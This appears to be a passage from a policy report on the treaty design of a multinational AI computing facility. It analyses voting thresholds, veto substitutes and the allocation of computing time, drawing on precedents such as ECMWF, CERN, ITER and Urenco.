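Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent, could take them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to build into it, would need two-thirds, so the United States could block any of them. If all the equity carried votes, it would need help to pass them, and the other founders' 15 per cent would be just enough, bringing the total to 67 per cent. Those founders could not block a major decision without about 18.4 more points from countries in good standing and later investors.

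In the summary, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The difference matters because companies and individuals can buy equity but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would then have 52/77 of the votes, or about 67.5 per cent, and could take major decisions alone under the draft treaty.

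It is also unclear whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing carries votes. The possible results are:

| Equity that carries votes | Voting total | US share of votes | Can the US pass major decisions alone under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| All except the reserved 10 per cent | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23 per cent on sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
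| Only the founders' equity | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

This could happen before companies and individuals buy the full 23 per cent. The United States reaches two-thirds once they hold 22 points if the reserved equity carries votes, or 12 points if it does not. The problem could also arise on the first day, before the project has sold any of the 23 per cent, unless the treaty specifies how to count unsold equity.

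Negotiators could fix this by requiring two-thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes. The United States would then always need nearly 15 percentage points from other countries. Requiring the consent of six founders, as in the summary, would be a stronger check because no purchase of equity could weaken it, but neither change would remove the American veto.

The author accepts American dominance because the project would otherwise probably not happen. The United States already leads in AI, and if it developed AGI alone or through its own companies, other countries would have even less say. Giving Washington a majority also allows quick decisions, and the author hopes that the two-thirds rule, kill switches and divided model weights would together restrain Washington when it matters most. Other democracies could improve their bargaining position by forming a coalition before they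 approach Washington.

This argument is reasonable for a project that needs the United States. It is much weaker for middle powers sharing a facility among themselves, because none of them is strong enough to demand a majority. They could use the second route in Intelsat's 1973 rules, a route that "Intelsat for AGI" leaves out.

The proposed treaty is also interim. Permanent arrangements would follow no later than five years after AGI was developed or in 2045, whichever came first. If the United States controlled AGI by then, it might have much less reason to make concessions than it had in the Intelsat talks.

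### Caps and headcount rules

By the blocking test, a cap on votes prevents a single-state veto only if it is no higher than a third for a two-thirds threshold, or a quarter for a 75 per cent threshold. Intelsat's 40 per cent cap would have been low enough only for thresholds of up to 60 per cent.

The treaty also needs a rule for votes above the cap. Suppose the ten-member body uses a 75 per cent threshold and the largest state has 30 of the 100 votes, capped at 25. If the five excess votes are cancelled, the total falls to 95, and the state can still block a proposal because its 25 votes are 26.3 per cent of that total. If the other nine states divide the five votes, as Intelsat's governors did, they have 75 votes and can pass a proposal without it.

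A state whose share of the votes is capped below its share of the cost may ask to pay less or refuse to join. The founders can make the cap easier to accept by applying it only to votes. A state that pays 30 per cent of the cost would then get 30 per cent of the members' computing time, even if it had only 25 per cent of the votes.

A headcount rule deals with vetoes more directly, because it works whatever the members' shares are. But the founders of a small facility should not copy Intelsat's figure of three. On a board of 20, "all but three" means 17 members, but on a board of five it means two. In the ten-member body, the choice of number has these effects:

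| A proposal also passes if it has the support of | States needed | Smallest share of payments that could pass it | Fewest states that could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members but one | 9 | 70% | 2 |
| All members but two | 8 | 50% | 3 |
| All members but three | 7 | 35% | 4 |

"All but three" would let states that pay 35 per cent of the cost commit the states that pay the other 65 per cent, which the large contributors are unlikely to accept. "All but one" removes every single-state veto and nothing else, and it still works if a member's share grows or another member leaves. For a group of five to ten states, it is probably the best rule to add to a weighted threshold. With three members it is a larger concession, because any two could overrule the third.

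Under a headcount rule, unlike a cap, a large state could bring in small allies to reach the number needed to block a decision. Intelsat limited this by giving board seats only to investors above a minimum share and making most smaller investors combine to get one. A computing treaty could do the same, or count only states that have paid for a minimum amount of hardware.

### Abstentions and absences

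The treaty must say whether a threshold refers to all votes or only to votes cast. EuroHPC's 75 per cent rule includes absent members' votes in the total, as did both of Intelsat's routes. Under such rules, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so a government can help to block a decision without openly taking sides. In the ten-member body with a two-thirds threshold, a proposal fails if the largest state opposes it and the 4 per cent state abstains, because only 66 per cent of all votes support it.

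ECMWF counts only votes for or against. CERN (2007) does the same for appointments such as committee chairs. If the ten-member body used this rule, the same proposal would pass with 66 of the 96 votes cast, or 69 per cent.

Counting only votes cast makes decisions easier, but it can give one state a temporary veto. If states with more than 10 per cent of the votes abstain in the ten-member body, the largest state holds over a third of the remaining votes and can block a decision alone. The same could happen at ECMWF, whose convention counts only the contributions of states "taking part in the vote". On the founding scale, if France, Britain and Ireland had abstained, West Germany's share of the counted contributions would have risen from 21 to 33.5 per cent. This assumes that an abstaining state does not take part in the vote, which the convention does not specify.

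A computing treaty could count only votes cast and add the "all but one" rule, excluding abstaining states from that count too. A single opponent would then always lose. The treaty should also set a quorum, so that two or three states cannot decide for everyone when the rest stay away. For a quorum, CERN and ECMWF require a majority of the states entitled to vote, which no single member can prevent in a group of three or more.

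### When the members cannot agree

Even without single-state vetoes, a group of members may block a budget. The treaty should say what happens then, because a facility cannot pay for electricity without a budget. Under the ECMWF convention, if the Council has not adopted a budget by the start of the year, the Director-General can spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's budget under each heading each month, as long as the month's total does not exceed one-twelfth of the draft budget. Member states must keep making provisional monthly contributions, and the Council can vote by double majority to allow higher spending.

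This rule would keep a computing facility running, but it might not pay for new chips. If the previous year's budget contained no money for hardware, the default budget would contain none either. The members could avoid this by including payments into the replacement reserve as an ordinary item in every budget. For a $1 billion machine with a four-year life, the default budget would then add about $21 million a month to the reserve until the members agreed on a new budget.

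A default budget also gives members that want to keep spending at last year's level little reason to compromise, because they can get that by blocking a new budget. Intelsat's 1964 rules, which lowered the required margin after 60 days, suggest a remedy, although the change mainly helped the United States. A computing treaty could require 75 per cent of the votes to pass a budget at first and two-thirds after 60 days. In the ten-member body, the largest state could then delay a budget for two months but would need an ally to block it.

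Members may not need to agree on new machines. ECMWF's Council can adopt optional programmes by a double majority, and any state can decline to join them. If members held separate shares in each machine, a computing facility could go further and let any group of them buy hardware at its own expense, as long as the site had enough space and power. Arden and Belmar could then buy the second machine even if Corrin voted against it, and Corrin would not have to pay.

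## Choosing the decisions that still need unanimity

Some governments would refuse to sign a treaty that applied the "all but one" rule to everything. A finance minister might accept losing a vote on cooling equipment, but not one that doubled the country's contribution. The founders therefore have to choose a short list of decisions that any state can still veto.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

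A state without a veto may have to pay for machines it does not want or reveal how its security services use the facility. The council might also admit a hostile government. A state that fears any of this will stay out, and the others will lose its contribution. A veto can therefore increase the group's membership and funding, even if nobody ever uses it.

But a veto also lets one government demand concessions in return for its consent. Suppose a new $1 billion machine with a four-year life needs every member's approval before it can start operating. If approval is delayed by six months, the machine loses $125 million of its value while idle. A state that can credibly threaten to hold out for that long can demand any concession that costs the others less than $125 million, because they would save money by agreeing.

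The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock combined these arguments in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They compared two costs of any voting rule:

- **External costs** are the harm a member expects from decisions that others impose on it. They fall as the rule requires more members to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because any member can then stop a decision that would harm it.
- **Decision-making costs** are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of members who must agree, most steeply near unanimity, when each remaining member can hold out for a better deal.

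The best voting rule requires agreement from the number of members, *k*, that minimizes the sum of the two costs. This number differs from one kind of decision to another, and Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority.

A rough calculation shows how much harder it is to get every state's consent than to get all but one. Suppose each of ten states has an independent 5 per cent chance of opposing any proposal. All ten will then agree on about 60 per cent of proposals, but about 91 per cent will pass if one state can be outvoted. With 25 states, only about 28 per cent would pass unanimously. Real governments don't object at random, and they can amend a proposal to win over an opponent, but that takes time.

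Unanimity also favours the existing arrangement. This does little harm in decisions about admitting a new member, but a lot in decisions about replacing ageing chips.

### ITER's budget

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity for the total budget, the division of costs, new members, the choice of director-general and several other matters. On everything else, the members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they vote, with weights that reflect their contributions. A weighted vote can pass an annual budget within the agreed total.

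A few decisions need only the consent of the members they affect. For example, the Council cannot change which components a member supplies unless that member agrees. Euratom, as host, must agree to decisions on safety and licensing.

In June 2024, ITER's director-general proposed a new baseline, the project's master plan for schedule and cost. The Council took the proposal "for further evaluation" (ITER, 2024). In November it endorsed only the "overall approach" and asked for lower costs and risks, but it approved a 2025 budget that followed the new plan (ITER, 2024). The Council reviewed the plan again in June 2025, and ITER (2025) said that work would continue under the plan's first phase until the end of 2028. A year later, ITER (2026) reported good progress under the plan. None of these announcements mentions approval of a new total budget.

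ITER does not blame the unanimity rule, and the members had technical and financial reasons to be careful. But the project kept going because its annual budgets did not need unanimous approval. A computing facility would benefit from the same division between decisions that need unanimity and annual budgets that don't.

ITER's previous baseline shows how one member's internal procedures can hold up the others. The European Commission presented the revised schedule and cost estimates in June 2017, but EU governments did not authorise it to approve the baseline until April 2018, according to Fusion for Energy's *EU Council mandates the Commission to formally approve the new ITER baseline* (2018). Weighted voting would probably not have avoided this delay, because Europe pays almost half of ITER's construction costs and could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

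### Urenco's contract with Brazil

Urenco, a company that enriches uranium, works under a stricter rule. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to create it in the Treaty of Almelo, published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971). A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the business and decides everything unanimously. The committee deals mainly with secrecy, safeguards against weapons use, exports, ownership of the companies and the sites of major plants. The companies run daily operations themselves.

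In the 1970s, Urenco agreed to supply fuel for two Brazilian reactors from 1981. Brazil planned to reprocess the spent fuel, which would yield plutonium, and the Dutch government wanted strict rules for storing the plutonium. In December 1977 the government accepted weaker terms than it had hoped for. The Dutch parliament then demanded a new agreement before Urenco delivered any fuel, according to the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1978).

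The CIA thought the Dutch had little leverage, despite their veto. It expected Britain and West Germany to supply Brazil on their own, even if this endangered the consortium. Some West German businessmen wanted an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau, in West Germany. When a British MP asked the energy secretary, Tony Benn, whether he would veto the exports himself, Benn replied that there was "no need for a veto", because the safeguards were adequate (Hansard, 1978).

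The Dutch and Brazilian governments set out the final terms in an exchange of notes, which the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad published as *Briefwisseling inzake de levering van verrijkt uranium aan Brazilië* (1978). If the IAEA had no plutonium storage scheme in time, the three Urenco governments and Brazil would set up a temporary one on the same principles. A Dutch statement attached to the notes added that one scheme or the other would be ready before any reprocessing began.

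These terms look somewhat firmer than those of December 1977, which had left the four governments to work out temporary safeguards later. Dutch resistance therefore probably shaped the deal but did not stop it. A veto gives a state little power if the other members can manage without that state. In a computing facility, a state that supplies only money would be easier to do without than one that hosts the machines.

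The three governments also had to agree on new plants. According to Hansard (1979), by February 1979 they had approved more capacity at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England, and a new German company that would later build a plant at Gronau. A package that gives every country something can work for three partners, but a computing group of ten that settled its disputes the same way might end up with ten small sites.

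### How CERN admits new members

Under the CERN convention, all member states must approve a new member, after at least three months' notice. Observer status requires only a two-thirds majority, according to CERN's *Council rules of procedure*.

Requiring unanimity can create extra work, as it did when Spain applied to join CERN. The members' governments had given their views on a Spanish application in 1956, and in April 1960 the Council's president asked them to confirm those views. Eight had agreed by mid-June, and Spain joined on 1 January 1961, according to CERN's *Spain joins*.

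Slovenia waited much longer. It had already applied by 2010, when the Council decided that every future member must first be an associate member, as CERN announced at the time. Slovenia signed its associate agreement in 2016. In December 2024, the Council considered its full membership, which required "Unanimity of all Member States", according to CERN's *Council Resolution for the Admission of the Republic of Slovenia* (2024). Slovenia became the 25th member in June 2025 (CERN, 2025).

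The voting rule probably explains little of this delay, because Israel joined much faster under the same rule. Israel expressed interest in 2008 and became a full member in January 2014, according to a presentation on CERN's enlargement (Tsesmelis, 2017). The vote to admit it was unanimous, although it was the first full member from outside Europe (Associated Press, *CERN votes to admit Israel as newest full member*, 2013).

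A trial period makes sense under unanimity, because each new member gains a veto over every later applicant. The delay does existing members little harm, since they keep their machines and votes in the meantime. It would harm them more if the computing facility needed the applicant's money for its next machine.

A group can also work with a new partner without giving it a seat. The three Urenco governments signed a separate treaty with France when it joined the centrifuge collaboration, and the treaty took effect in July 2006 (Laka's *Treaty of Cardiff*, 2005).

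### Substitutes for a veto

An opt-out lets a state avoid paying for a project without stopping the others from going ahead. Intelsat used one for separate satellites that only some members wanted. It could pay for and own such a satellite only if every investor agreed. Otherwise, the members that wanted the satellite could still have it, but they had to own it themselves and pay its full cost, plus part of Intelsat's overheads.

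Opt-outs can cause trouble if states leave a project halfway through. CERN's Council can set a minimum period for taking part in a programme and a spending limit for that period. It can then change either only if no participating state votes against the change. Each state has to stay for the minimum period, but it knows the spending limit before it commits.

An opt-out cannot protect a state from a decision that affects everyone, such as the admission of a hostile government. A time-limited delay may help by giving the state time to negotiate or find allies. The Treaty of Almelo has a similar waiting period. A government that wants to start a new centrifuge research programme for commercial use must first offer it to the joint companies. If they do not accept within four months, the government can go ahead alone.

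Four months is a twelfth of the life of a typical AI chip, so a computing treaty should set a shorter limit on how long an objection can delay a decision, perhaps 60 days. The delays from all objections to a proposal should run at the same time. Otherwise ten states could object in turn and hold up a purchase for 20 months.

States will also want a security exception, which lets them depart from the rules to protect national security. In the existing treaties, they usually judge for themselves when it applies. CERN's members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. This does little damage, because it covers only information that the state already holds. The exception in the Treaty of Almelo is more dangerous, because any of the three governments can keep a dispute from going to arbitration by objecting on security grounds. A government could therefore break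 a promise and then block the case against it.

A computing treaty could let a state act immediately on security grounds but require it to justify the action within 30 days to a panel chosen by the other members. The panel would check whether a real security problem existed and whether the action had any connection to it. A World Trade Organization panel took a similar approach in 2019, when Russia argued that no outside body could review its security reasons for restricting Ukrainian goods in transit. The panel reviewed those reasons and ruled in Russia's favour.

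Some evidence will be secret, so panel members would need security clearance. The exception should cover only the state's own information, staff and data. If it also covered other members' computing time, the state could use it to veto their access.

For a state that mainly wants computing time, a protected access right is better than a veto. Under such a right, the council cannot reduce the state's guaranteed time without its written consent, however large the majority. If the invented state of Belmar had this right to its 2,700 accelerators, the majority could not cut its access, but Belmar could not force concessions from Arden and Corrin by keeping their accelerators idle.

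The treaty must also prevent indirect cuts. A council could leave Belmar's hours unchanged but move its work to older chips, charge it more or put its jobs at the back of the queue. The guarantee should specify the type of chip, the price and the maximum wait, and the council should need Belmar's consent to worsen any of them.

The Treaty of Almelo also protects access to new capacity. The joint companies must meet orders from customers in the three countries, even if they have to build a new plant, provided that the customer's country supplies any money that the companies and the other governments will not provide. A similar clause would let a member of a computing facility pay to expand its own share.

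### Which rule fits which decision

With these substitutes available, a computing facility needs unanimity for only a few decisions:

| Decision | Suggested rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daily operation | The director decides; a simple majority can overrule | Decisions are frequent and easy to reverse, and delay leaves chips idle |
| Annual budget | Larger majority, within a spending limit for each member | The facility needs money every year, and the limit protects members |
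| New site | Larger majority, plus the consent of the new host | Members can decline to pay for it |
| New member | Unanimity; a larger majority for customers without votes | A new member gains votes and may learn secrets |
| Military use | Unanimity to relax the treaty's limits | Some states may have joined because of those limits |
| Open release of model weights | Unanimity among the states that paid for the training | Nobody can reverse it |
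| Treaty amendment | Unanimity for the main promises; a larger majority for technical annexes | States joined because of the promises, but technical rules soon become outdated |
| Change to access rights | Consent of each state that would lose by it | Other states do not need a veto |

The rule for model weights is the most debatable. Forethought would apply its two-thirds rule for major decisions and encrypt the weights so that decrypting them required the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Up to a third of the founders could therefore be overruled even if they considered a model too dangerous to release. Unanimity seems safer, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, whereas the members can always publish withheld weights later.

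A state could abuse its veto over releasing a model to protect its own companies from competition. The treaty can limit the damage by giving every state that paid for the training its own copy of the weights, which the others cannot withhold. Suspending a dangerous model should be much easier than releasing one, since the members can reverse a suspension. The treaty could let a third of the participating states suspend a jointly run model for a week while the council considers what to do.

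Military use raises a similar problem, because a neutral country might have to leave if the others voted to allow weapons research. The ITER agreement restricts the project's technology to peaceful purposes but lets members do as they like with technology they developed independently. A computing treaty could likewise keep military work off the shared machines but let members do it elsewhere.

The ITER agreement requires the Council to recommend an amendment unanimously and every member to then ratify it, so a government can block a change in the Council or later by simply failing to ratify it. A computing treaty could instead let amendments to technical annexes take effect after a fixed period unless a blocking minority objects. But the treaty should require unanimity to move any decision from the unanimity list to a majority vote. Otherwise a majority could abolish a veto and then take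 the decision that the veto was meant to prevent.

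## Dividing the computing time

The treaty must specify how much computing time each member is guaranteed, precisely enough for an arbitrator to tell whether the facility provided it. Otherwise, a rule that the council cannot cut a member's guaranteed time without that member's consent offers little protection.

### What an access clause must fix

An access clause should settle eight points:

| Point | What to state | Risk if the treaty leaves it out |
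|---|---|---|
| Amount | A percentage of each machine, with a minimum number of hours | The council decides what is enough |
| Unit of measurement | Hours on a named type of chip | The operator supplies the same hours on slower chips |
| Priority | The longest time that a member's work can wait | The member's jobs run only after everyone else's |
| Price | Running costs only, at one rate for all members | The council prices a member out |
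| Permitted uses | A short list of banned uses | A majority later bans a member's main use |
| Carry-over | How much unused time a member keeps, and for how long | Members lose it, or all try to catch up at once |
| Resale | Free between members; council consent for outsiders | Hours reach a buyer that other members distrust |
| New hardware | Who gets time on upgrades and replacements | The guarantee ends with the first machine |

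Existing bodies have settled several of these points. ECMWF, the European weather centre, does not charge its members for computer time. Under the Council of the European Union's January 2026 amendment, the public share of computing time in the EU's gigafactories will match the public share of the hardware cost. Public bodies can use the EU's share of the time for free, and so can small companies for their own innovation work.

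Limits on how a country can use its computing time can matter as much as how much time it gets. According to CCCA (2022), an Austrian network of climate researchers, Austria had 400–450 million of ECMWF's billing units to give out in 2022, but the call for projects excluded those with a commercial focus. A similar rule in an AI facility would shut out many of the companies that governments want to help.

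The gigafactory rules guarantee the EU's computing time on new hardware for at least five years, and for longer if the site is substantially upgraded. If EuroHPC transfers its share of the hardware to the consortium, the EU receives that share's remaining value as computing time. Under the European Union's 2021 regulation, the EU also keeps its percentage of the time when more states join the group behind a EuroHPC supercomputer, so the newcomers' time must come from the other states' share. Small founders of a computing facility would be wise to ask for the same protection.

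### A fair share or a fixed number of hours

A treaty that promised each member "a fair share" would give an arbitrator no standard to apply. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) uses a common philosophical account of fairness, under which people should receive a scarce good in proportion to the strength of their claims. Somebody must therefore decide which claims count and how strong each one is.

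Suppose a member state paid for 30 per cent of a facility, has 20 per cent of the members' population and submits 40 per cent of the research proposals. Any of these figures could be its fair share of the computing time. Lane and colleagues would have the host organisation consult everyone affected and then decide for itself. That may suit a national research computer, such as the small quantum machine in the Netherlands that they studied, but in a facility shared by several states it would let the host judge its partners' claims against its own.

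A fixed number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour each) is easy to enforce, but it loses value over time. If training costs grow as the Oxford blueprint projects, an allocation large enough for one leading training run at the start would cover about 3 per cent of one four years later if the price of a chip-hour stayed the same, and less if it fell.

A fixed number of hours can also become too generous. A facility with 10,000 accelerators can deliver 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so Corrin's quarter is 21.9 million. If the council replaced the 10,000 accelerators with 5,000 that were each three times as fast, Corrin's hours would take up half of the new machine's time.

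One remedy is to count work instead of hours, so that an hour on a chip three times as fast counts as three units. ECMWF uses a unit of this kind. According to its user guide, ECMWF multiplies the number of processor cores by the time they run and by a fixed factor, so an hour on one core counts as about 19 units.

Whoever sets the exchange rate between chips can change the members' shares. Sigma2, Norway's national computing provider, bills an hour on one of the LUMI supercomputer's GPUs as 16 hours on an ordinary processor core, according to its *User contribution model (Pricing)*. GRNET's *Billing Policy* counts an hour on an Nvidia A100 in a Greek supercomputer as 32 core hours. The chips and price lists differ, but both rates are administrative choices. If a council raised the charge for a new chip from three units an hour to four, a member with a fixed number of units would get a quarter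 fewer hours on it.

According to LUMI, it allocates GPU-hours, ordinary processor hours and storage separately, which avoids most of this problem. A computing treaty could do the same and give each member a percentage of every type of chip in the machines it has paid for. The treaty would still need to guarantee a minimum number of hours, because if the host switched off half of a machine, a 25 per cent share would be only an eighth of the original capacity.

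### ECMWF's formula

ECMWF's convention guarantees members only a "sufficient" part of its computing capacity. The Council sets the size of that part in guidelines, which it amended in 2016, 2021 and 2024. ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2025) allocate at least 25 per cent of the supercomputer to the member states. According to a presentation by ECMWF's computing staff, the Centre uses another quarter for its own urgent forecasting, and its research department uses the rest.

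The Council first sets aside up to 10 per cent of the members' quarter for special projects, which are scientific experiments likely to interest researchers in general. It then divides 35 per cent of the remainder equally among the states and 65 per cent in proportion to what each state pays. ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2022) used the same percentages.

If there are 20 members and the special projects take the full 10 per cent, a state that pays a fraction *c* of the contributions receives this fraction of the members' pool:

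0.9 × (0.35 ÷ 20 + 0.65 × *c*)

The table compares the result with a division by payment alone, after the same deduction. All figures are percentages:

| State's contribution | From the equal part | From the part based on payment | Total share of the pool | Share if only payment counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

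States that pay less than the average (5 per cent in a group of 20) gain from the equal part. The smallest contributor in the table gets about four times as much time as it would if time were divided by payment alone, and the largest loses more than a quarter of its time. Each new member also reduces each state's share of the equal part. With ECMWF's present 23 members, that share is 1.4 per cent of the pool instead of 1.6.

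The large contributors probably accept this because they mainly want the forecasts. The pool is only a quarter of the machine, so the state paying 20 per cent gives up little more than 1 per cent of the total. In an AI facility, where computing time is the main benefit, large contributors would have more reason to object. They might accept dividing a smaller part of the time equally. If 20 members divided 10 per cent of the time equally and 90 per cent by payment, with no special projects, the smallest state in the table would get 0.95 per cent, nearly double its share of the payments, and the largest would still get 18.5 per cent.

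ECMWF made a separate rule for the GPUs it bought in 2024 for machine learning. It keeps half for itself, gives a quarter to the member states for their own use, and reserves the other quarter for member states working on a joint machine-learning project. The members' total share is twice the usual minimum. The joint project now includes 17 national weather services, according to Meteorological Technology International.

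ECMWF's *Special Project application* lists 3.85 billion billing units as available for special projects in 2025. If that was the full 10 per cent, the members' pool was about 38.5 billion units, equivalent to roughly 230,000 processor cores running all year. The supercomputer has just over a million cores, so, allowing for some downtime, the members' share was close to the promised quarter.

The guidelines expect members to use their time evenly through the year, in 12 monthly periods, so they cannot save it for one large job. When the machine is very busy, the Centre may limit a state to twice its monthly allowance. The Centre can also use any time a member leaves unused. These rules suit weather services, which run similar jobs every day. An AI developer may need most of a year's allocation within three months, but if the machine is very busy, the Centre could limit it to half the year's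 allocation in that time.

### Payment or merit

LUMI divides its computing time by both payment and scientific merit. Each state in its consortium distributes the time it has paid for under its own rules. In Norway, a national committee evaluates proposals and decides which projects get time, according to guidelines from Sigma2 (2026). EuroHPC awards its half through peer review, in which scientists and technical experts compare proposals. Up to 20 per cent of that half can go to companies.

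Peer review can help a country that could not afford a share. Montenegro does not belong to the LUMI consortium, but a Montenegrin project to reconstruct past weather won 4,000 node hours on LUMI over 12 months, according to EuroCC Montenegro's *EuroHPC Allocation secured resources*. (A node is one of the many linked computers that make up a supercomputer.)

EuroHPC's AI awards are larger. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025) lists awards of 20,000 to 90,000 node hours over six months for scientific AI projects, with a one-month review. Companies can get fixed allocations of 5,000 GPU hours for up to three months. By comparison, an early 2024 version of ECMWF's AI weather model trained on 64 GPUs for about a week, or nearly 11,000 GPU hours.

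CERN also selects its experiments on merit, after committees of physicists review the proposals. Selecting on merit is easier at a particle accelerator than at a shared computing facility, because several experiments can record collisions on the same ring at once and the results are published. Two AI developers cannot use the same chip-hour, and they may not want to publish their results.

Awarding computing time on merit is a poor way to guarantee access. A government cannot promise hospitals an AI service if it has to win a competition for computing time every six months. It may also have to describe confidential work to reviewers from rival countries. Reviewers can compare two physics proposals, but they have no obvious way to compare a physics proposal with a tax office's chatbot. States with strong universities would probably win most of the computing time, regardless of how much they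 had paid.

But dividing time by payment alone can leave good projects without any while a member's allocation goes unused. ECMWF's special projects are a compromise, because they take at most a tenth of the members' pool and don't affect the rest of each state's allocation. Under ECMWF's *Guidelines for the Handling of Applications from Member States for Computer Time* (2026), which use a new name for these projects, the Centre ranks proposals by their relevance to its objectives. Its scientific committee reviews them only if applicants request more time than is available. Each project can request at most 8 per cent of the special-project time in a year, and the Centre reserves a fifth of that time for late applications and projects that use up their share.

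A computing treaty could divide about 90 per cent of the time among members according to what they pay and award the rest on merit. It should also allow a small part to be given to urgent work without a competition. LUMI has a "director's share" for such cases, which can include simulations during an epidemic.

### Training runs that need the whole machine

Most supercomputers serve many users at once, so a scheduler can fit their jobs around one another. ECMWF runs more than 500,000 jobs a day. A large training run is much harder to fit in, because it may need every chip for months.

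EuroHPC's usual allocations are far too small for a training run that occupies 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, which needs 21.6 million chip-hours. An allocation of 90,000 node hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, such as LUMI, provides 360,000 GPU hours, one-sixtieth of that amount. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which has about 24,000 GPUs, could deliver 360,000 GPU hours in 15 hours. EuroHPC has a separate "extreme scale" mode for very demanding projects, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, but applicants still have to compete for it.

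Members could take turns with the whole machine, or each could keep a fixed part of it, called a partition. The table shows what this would mean for the three invented states, and for a state with a 5 per cent share in a larger group. It assumes that a run on half as many chips takes twice as long:

| State | Share of the time | Days a year with the whole machine | Days needed for the 90-day run on its own partition |
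|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 45% | 164 | 200 |
| Belmar | 30% | 110 | 300 |
| Corrin | 25% | 91 | 360 |
| A small member | 5% | 18 | 1,800 |

**Taking turns** gives Arden, Belmar and Corrin a finished model much sooner than partitions would. Each has enough time for at least one full run a year, but the small member would have to save its days for almost five years for one, by which time the chips would be obsolete. Turns also leave the other members without the machine for three months at a time, which is unacceptable if they use it to run public services.

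The order of the turns matters because the first state to use a new machine gets it when it is most valuable. The members could draw lots for the first round and reverse the order in the next. They should also set an end date for each turn. A training program can save its progress, so a state whose run is late can stop and resume it in its next turn. If broken chips caused the delay, the facility should give the state extra time.

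Reserved partitions are better for services that must always be available. They also make it easier to keep members' data apart and to check that each state has received its share. But a partition is wasteful when its owner has nothing to run. LUMI reserves no hardware for any partner, and all users can use the whole system through a common queue.

ECMWF protects urgent work without leaving machines idle. Its supercomputer has four clusters, and it keeps urgent forecasts small enough to fit on two of them. Those two clusters stay open to other users, and research jobs fill the remaining space. An AI facility could likewise let other members use an idle partition, provided the owner can take it back at short notice. Members could also pay for any time they reserve, whether they use it or not, as Sigma2's customers do.

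**Joint runs** are the most realistic option for small members. If five states with 5 per cent each pooled their time, they could use the whole machine for 91 days a year, enough for one run, and each could keep a copy of the model. They would have to agree on the training data, the languages and the safety tests, which would be hard for states with competing AI companies.

The gigafactory rules allow a more open kind of joint run. EuroHPC can give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models. It must choose these projects through an EU-wide competition, and states can add their own time. In a treaty-based facility, a majority that wants a joint run should use only its own members' time. Otherwise Belmar could again lose its allocation to a project it voted against.

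**Tradable hours** would let members change the timetable without a council vote. The small member could sell its 18 days each year to a state that needs them, or lend them in return for more time later. On a $1 billion machine with a four-year life, the hardware cost of those 18 days is $12.5 million. If the machine loses value evenly over its life, an hour in the first year is worth 1.4 times as much as an hour in the second, so a member that lends 30 days in the first year should get back 42 in the second.

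Trading has dangers in a small group. The richest member could buy most of the computing time, and a government short of money might sell hours that its hospitals will need. The treaty could limit how much one state may buy and prevent states from selling the time they need for essential services. ECMWF offers little evidence on trading because its members can move time between their own projects, but its guidelines do not provide for sales between members.

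A facility would probably need to combine permanent shares with turns. Arden, Belmar and Corrin could permanently divide 2,000 of their 10,000 accelerators for daily services and take turns using the other 8,000. The 90-day training run would then take about 16 weeks. Corrin would have enough time for one run every 15 months, Belmar for one roughly every year and Arden for one every eight months. They could trade or combine turns. Their daily services would never have to stop for someone else's training run.

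### Checking the allocation

A member needs to know how much time it has used, and most computing centres already report this. ECMWF checks every account daily, warns users at 90 per cent of their allocation and tells them to stop at 100 per cent. LUMI gives users a command that shows the hours allocated to and used by each of their projects. The European Weather Cloud's *Accounting Dashboard* describes a system that deducts cloud use hourly from a yearly budget.

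These tools show a state how much it has used, but not whether the host has taken more than its share. The draft contract for mid-range supercomputers in the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Hosting Agreement* (2022) goes further by requiring the host to record the use of the machine in a form that auditors can trace, keep the records online for at least 90 days and submit an audit report every year. EuroHPC can inspect the site with seven days' notice or send outside auditors. The host must also provide the same quality of service to all users.

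The draft gives audit rights to EuroHPC, not to each state that helped pay for the machine. A computing treaty should let any member order an audit, because the council might not want to investigate its host. The auditors would need records of every member's hours, the type of chip, the waiting times and when the machine was down. They would not need to see anyone's data or models.

They could then check whether the figures add up. In a 30-day month, 10,000 accelerators can deliver 7.2 million chip-hours. If the records show 6.3 million hours of members' work, 500,000 hours of repairs and 200,000 idle hours, another 200,000 are unaccounted for, as if someone had used about 278 chips all month without recording it. At about 1,000 watts per chip, that use would consume about 200 megawatt-hours of electricity. A meter that the host does not control would therefore provide a check, but only a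 rough one, because idle chips also draw power.

Members should also run a standard test program at random times to check whether the operator has moved their work to slower chips or a congested part of the network. A count of hours would not show this.

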